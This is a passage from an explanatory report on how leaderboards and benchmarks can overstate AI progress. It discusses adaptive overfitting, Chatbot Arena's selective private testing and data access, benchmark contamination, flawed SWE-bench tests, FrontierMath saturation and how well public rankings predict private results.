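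On an ordinary leaderboard, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can make the worst-case error about ten times as large. With the Ladder, the theoretical limit on the error rises by only about a quarter. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for this protection grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can still allow severe overfitting when the test set is small.

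### How much overfitting happens in practice

Real competitions have shown much less overfitting than the attack might suggest. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition website. Kaggle shows participants their scores on one part of the test data and uses a hidden part for the final ranking. Scores on the two parts were close, and the Ladder would have changed the top ten only slightly. A larger problem was the similarity of the submissions, since the first-placed one was significantly different from only two of the next nine on the hidden data.

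Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and hidden scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. They found little or no sign of adaptive overfitting in most. Even among the best submissions, any effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or had not divided the data at random. In one, the organisers had divided brain recordings by person, so the public and hidden parts were not equivalent.

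The study covered only classification, in which a system chooses among fixed answers. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the M5 forecasting competition as a classic case of a drastic change between public and hidden scores, though such a change can have causes other than overfitting.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether years of competition had distorted two famous image-recognition benchmarks. They collected new photographs by following the original procedures as closely as possible, then tested old and new models on them. These are some of the results for ImageNet:

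| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model scored lower on the new photographs, but the order of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If developers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test, the later models should have lost more of their advantage. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs were slightly harder. The rankings were therefore fairly reliable, but the scores were not, which matters for claims of human-level performance because they depend on the scores as well as the rankings.

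The closest evidence from language technology comes from a search-engine benchmark. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the top system on the public leaderboard ranked third or fourth on average, depending on the measure, when tested on private queries. There were only 45 private queries, compared with 5,793 public ones, so some change in rank was likely even without overfitting.

These studies make adaptive overfitting seem a smaller danger than the theory suggests, but none of them tested translation. They also changed the data while keeping the same scoring method. This works well for photographs, where a label is usually right or wrong. In translation, however, the WMT25 results suggest that new texts do not protect against metric tuning.

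### What competition does well

A common test also makes wrong claims easier to detect. Toral, Läubli and their colleagues could examine Microsoft's claim quickly because it concerned a public test set and the company had released its data. Shared tasks also give researchers a place to publish disappointing results. Two of the 2026 findings papers listed by Machine Translate are subtitled "No Free Lunch at Extreme Compression" and "Small Models Are Not Yet Polyglots".

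Small groups can also compete. The programme for WMT26's general task includes three single-author papers, one of which describes a system built from dictionaries and grammar rules. In WMT25, Algharb, a system adapted from an open model with 14 billion parameters, was the sole first-place machine system for English–Chinese, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A team without the money to train a leading model can therefore show that its method works, as long as the organisers have people read its output.

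### Languages and subjects without a leaderboard

A leaderboard also influences which languages and subjects researchers work on. WMT concentrated on news for more than a decade. Hassan and colleagues attribute the interest in news to its commercial importance, the large amount of translated news online and a long history of government-funded evaluations. In 2014, the translation task paired English with only German, French, Czech, Russian and Hindi.

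Adding languages to a leaderboard does not guarantee that developers will give each one attention. If a ranking averages 23 language pairs equally, the number WMT26 covered, a 10-point improvement in one pair raises the average by only 0.43 points. A half-point improvement in every pair would raise it by 0.5 points, though few users might notice. WMT's official results rank each pair separately, which gives developers who specialize in particular pairs a better chance of ranking well.

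The WMT26 programme includes two teams that worked specifically on Belarusian and one that worked on Ligurian and Ladin, two minority languages of Italy. The teams may have worked on these languages partly because the task included them. But the task may have included Ligurian and Ladin because researchers already cared about them, since two members of that team also helped write the organisers' findings paper.

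A leaderboard rank is of limited use if the metric works poorly for the language. WMT25 had no human evaluation or reference translations for Marathi, and the automatic metrics agreed with one another unusually poorly. Six systems also produced some output in the wrong language, including text partly or mostly in Hindi. A team that relied on these scores could easily spend time on changes that didn't help Marathi speakers.

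If no public test contains hospital discharge letters, a researcher who learns to translate them better has no rank to report, and a developer has no first-place result to advertise. A hospital can use a private test to choose among existing systems, but that test gives developers no reason to improve theirs. The hospital could also submit invented letters to WMT as a test suite, which would show developers where their systems fail.

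## The same problems on leaderboards for general language models

General-purpose language models also compete on public test sets and leaderboards, where most of the problems found in translation recur. Developers can train on the test material, publish the best of many versions, or tune a model to whatever the scoring rewards. The main difference is that software can check many of the answers. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a mathematical answer is usually right or wrong, so an answer that only sounds good gets no credit. But people write the questions and the checks, and they make mistakes. Like translation, open-ended requests such as asking for advice on a difficult email have no answer key.

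### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

The best-known leaderboard for open-ended requests is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which opened in 2023. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength π and assumes that:

probability that model i beats model j = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

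The scores are based on the model strengths that best fit the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The method can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as shared opponents connect them. Visitors keep writing new requests, so developers have no fixed test to memorise.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on about 2 million of these contests and concluded that the site's practices favoured a few large companies. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that visitors saw a Cohere model less often than its rivals.

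### Testing many versions in private

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 anonymous models from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta's appeared shortly before it released Llama 4. A company could test many versions and publish only the highest score. This inflates the published score, just as reporting the best of ten runs inflates a translation team's score.

To measure the effect, the researchers submitted pairs of Cohere's own models without telling Arena how they were related.

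| Models submitted | Lower score | Higher score | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 | 1069 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 | 1097 | 9 |

A 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the time, so the identical copies received noticeably different ranks despite little difference in votes. Arena replied that their margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise.

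The size of the benefit is less clear. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but their paper reports its results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

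New votes correct for luck, but they do not remove the advantage of choosing a version that Arena's visitors really prefer. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will fit their models to one group of visitors, and a company whose customers ask different questions from Arena's visitors has reason to share that worry.

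The model ranked on a leaderboard can differ from the one people get, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

### Unequal access to the votes and requests

Companies also learn what visitors ask. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every request sent to it, while a developer whose model runs on another company's servers could ask for only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, compared with a combined 29.7% for 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

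Old requests help a developer prepare for new ones because some requests recur. About 7.3% of the requests Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests.

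| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU knowledge score fell slightly. Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set and an LLM judge instead of visitors' votes, so it cannot show how many Arena points a company would gain. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so it is a poor check of whether the model got better at answering ordinary requests elsewhere. The experiment does show that Arena data helps a model do well on Arena-like requests.

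Part of the dispute was about which models count as open. Arena rejected a figure of 8.8% for open-source models, saying that open models accounted for 40.9%. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Retired models cause another problem, because their scores reflect an older mix of requests. WMT avoids this by having every system translate the same texts. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The share of requests in Russian had risen from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a retired model that was good at Russian would keep a score based mostly on English. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

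### What Arena has changed

The table compares the five main recommendations from Singh and colleagues with the rules in Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena still sends the results for unreleased models privately to their developers, who can withdraw a model |
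| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several versions allowed, with no fixed number |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such requirement |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena now marks a score as preliminary if the votes came in before the model's release, and removes the mark only after it has enough new votes. It first proposed this only for cases with more than 10 private versions, but the current rule covers every model tested anonymously. A company that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Both rules were already in the 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

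These changes deal fairly well with lucky scores and switched models, but they do less about unequal data because Arena still gives developers the conversations from tests of their unreleased models. A buyer should treat a small lead on Arena as weak evidence and ignore a preliminary lead.

### New arithmetic problems for old models

When answers are easy to check, researchers can look for memorisation by writing new questions of the same difficulty. In 2021, OpenAI released GSM8K, a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI had people write a new set, GSM1k, and matched it to GSM8K on measures such as the share of problems people could solve and the number of steps required. WMT's old and new texts are harder to compare because their difficulty can change from year to year.

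*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. The largest drop was 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a revised one. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. Many of the models that did worse still solved a large share of the new problems, so they had learned some arithmetic as well as some of the test problems.

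Those models are now old, but developers still use this kind of check. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models may have read about older flaws in training, OpenAI also made a version from flaws published between June and August 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports that Astra scores 100% on the original and 39% on the new version. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 78.5% and 5.5%.

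The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the fall does not prove memorisation. Astra's lead was larger on the new version, so memorising old flaws is unlikely to explain that lead.

### When the automatic check is wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a coding test made from 500 real problems in public Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. It passes only if the changed code passes tests that the model was not shown. Developers widely used the benchmark to report progress until OpenAI stopped using it and advised others to do the same.

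OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%)** rejected correct solutions because of details that did not matter. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
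- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%)** checked for features that the description had not requested. One description covered a single fault, but the tests covered three.
- **Other flaws** affected 5.1%.

A narrow test has the same weakness as a single reference translation. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 struggled to solve, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. The flawed problems it found number about 82, or 16% of the set's 500 problems. If no model could pass those without knowing the hidden requirements, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

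OpenAI also found that some models had learned the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the description did not mention, and correctly linked it to a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce exact details of some problems or their solutions. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that its questions had not revealed too much.

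This is good evidence of contamination, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added to scores. The case against the benchmark is strongest when it is used to compare leading models whose scores differ by a few points. Earlier gains were probably more meaningful, and OpenAI says the test gave a strong signal when it was new. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

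Scores can also depend on the setup, much as BLEU scores depend on the tokeniser. Reiter (2025) describes a researcher who ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter says OpenAI's changes to the setup were perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. Its own checks found some contamination there too, though less often, and no model could recite a complete solution.

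### From 6% to 98% in 14 months

FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI launched in July 2025, shows how quickly a hard benchmark can become saturated. Its research-level problems can take a specialist days. The model submits a short program that produces the answer, and software checks the answer. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a best score of 6.3% that month, and most leading models scored zero.

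| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (July 2025) | Original | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Corrected | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Corrected | 97.6% |

The last score means that Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems.

Part of the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and Fable 5 came from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and seven removed ones, out of 50. If all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly in their original form, no model could have scored much above 60%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the corrections, while the ranking stayed similar. In November 2025, Epoch had also begun letting models read and write ten times as much text per problem,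 because they kept reaching the previous limit.

Another possible explanation for the rise is that OpenAI had seen some of the answers. It paid for the development of FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems and solutions, while Epoch withholds the rest. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compare the two parts:

| Model and test | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
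|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 (easier problems) | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI could not see, which is the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The withheld problems may be easier, and there are only 20 of them, so memorisation could still have had a small effect. But the result makes cheating a poor explanation for the large rise.

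### Problems that nobody had solved

Stronger evidence of real progress comes from problems with no known answer. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October 2026 release of results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its model attempted. The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs, but a model could not have produced hundreds of new results by memorising a benchmark. The saturation of Tier 4 therefore reflects a large gain in mathematical ability.

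These successes do not show how different models would do on the same problems with the same resources, so a fixed test is still needed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced one with 68 conjectures linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and has to write a Lean proof or disproof. Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored zero, so this harder benchmark still had room for progress in the month that another one ended.

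### The cost of private and renewed questions

Private questions are harder to train on, but outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Epoch eventually found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, including the easier tiers. Someone also has to pay for the questions. OpenAI's funding made FrontierMath possible, but it also gave OpenAI access that its competitors did not have. OpenAI recommends more tests written privately by experts and graded by trained reviewers, but acknowledges that these require a lot of resources.

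New questions avoid some of this secrecy because the organisers can publish each batch after the test. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, does this. For its third batch, in October 2026, thirty experts met for two days to grade anonymous solutions to ten problems. First Proof (2026) reports these results:

| System | Correct answers | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, which uses GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
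| GPT-6 Astra alone | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| A system using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

The experts found problems that an automatic check of the final answer would miss. For example, only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. But a test of ten problems can distinguish only very different systems. Seven correct answers out of ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%. ProofCouncil and the underlying OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch, but this could be partly because the questions were easier.

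A test made of open problems is harder to renew. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many from OpenAI's release. Future models may train on those solutions. Epoch can remove the solved conjectures and rescore every model on the rest, but that would already leave only 51, which would tend to be the hardest.

### What a combined scale hides

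Combining many benchmarks keeps a scale useful after some of them become saturated. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates an ability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a steepness a for each benchmark, so that the expected scores fit the observed ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. A model far above that level scores close to 100%, so harder benchmarks determine its place on the scale. Models do not all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

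The disadvantage is that a single score doesn't show what a model is good at. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering, Fable leads 167 to 164. A software company that chose by the overall score would pick the model that did worse on the relevant tests. Astra's two-point overall lead is also small, equal to about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate.

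The winner can change with the combination used. Artificial Analysis (2026) found Astra and Fable tied on its Intelligence Index, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task. OpenAI's announcement lists version 4.1.1 of that index, on which Fable leads 65.7 to 61.2. The difference may come from the version or the settings, so anyone who cites such an index needs to give both.

### How well public rankings predict private results

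Companies also test models on their own work, for the same reason the pump maker tests translation systems on its own manuals. OpenAI's announcement allows a small comparison between public coding tests and a private test of moving databases from one system to another.

| Model | DeepSWE (public) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | OpenAI's database migration tasks (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% | 63.9% |
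| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% | 57.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% | 42.7% |

DeepSWE put Astra first, as the private test did, but ranked the other three models in reverse order. Astra led Sol by 1.4 points on DeepSWE and by 21.2 points on the migration tasks. Terminal-Bench ranked all four models in the same order as the private test, so for this job the choice of public test mattered more than whether the test was public.

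Four models are too few to establish a general rule. Two unrelated tests would rank four models in the same order by chance one time in 24, and OpenAI's announcement contains several other public tests that could have matched instead. OpenAI also chose the private tasks and had an interest in the result. Its announcement quotes the trading firm Jane Street saying that Astra did best on the firm's internal coding tests, but gives no scores for them. Another company could use Terminal-Bench to help select candidate models for database work, then test them on a sample of its own databases before choosing one.
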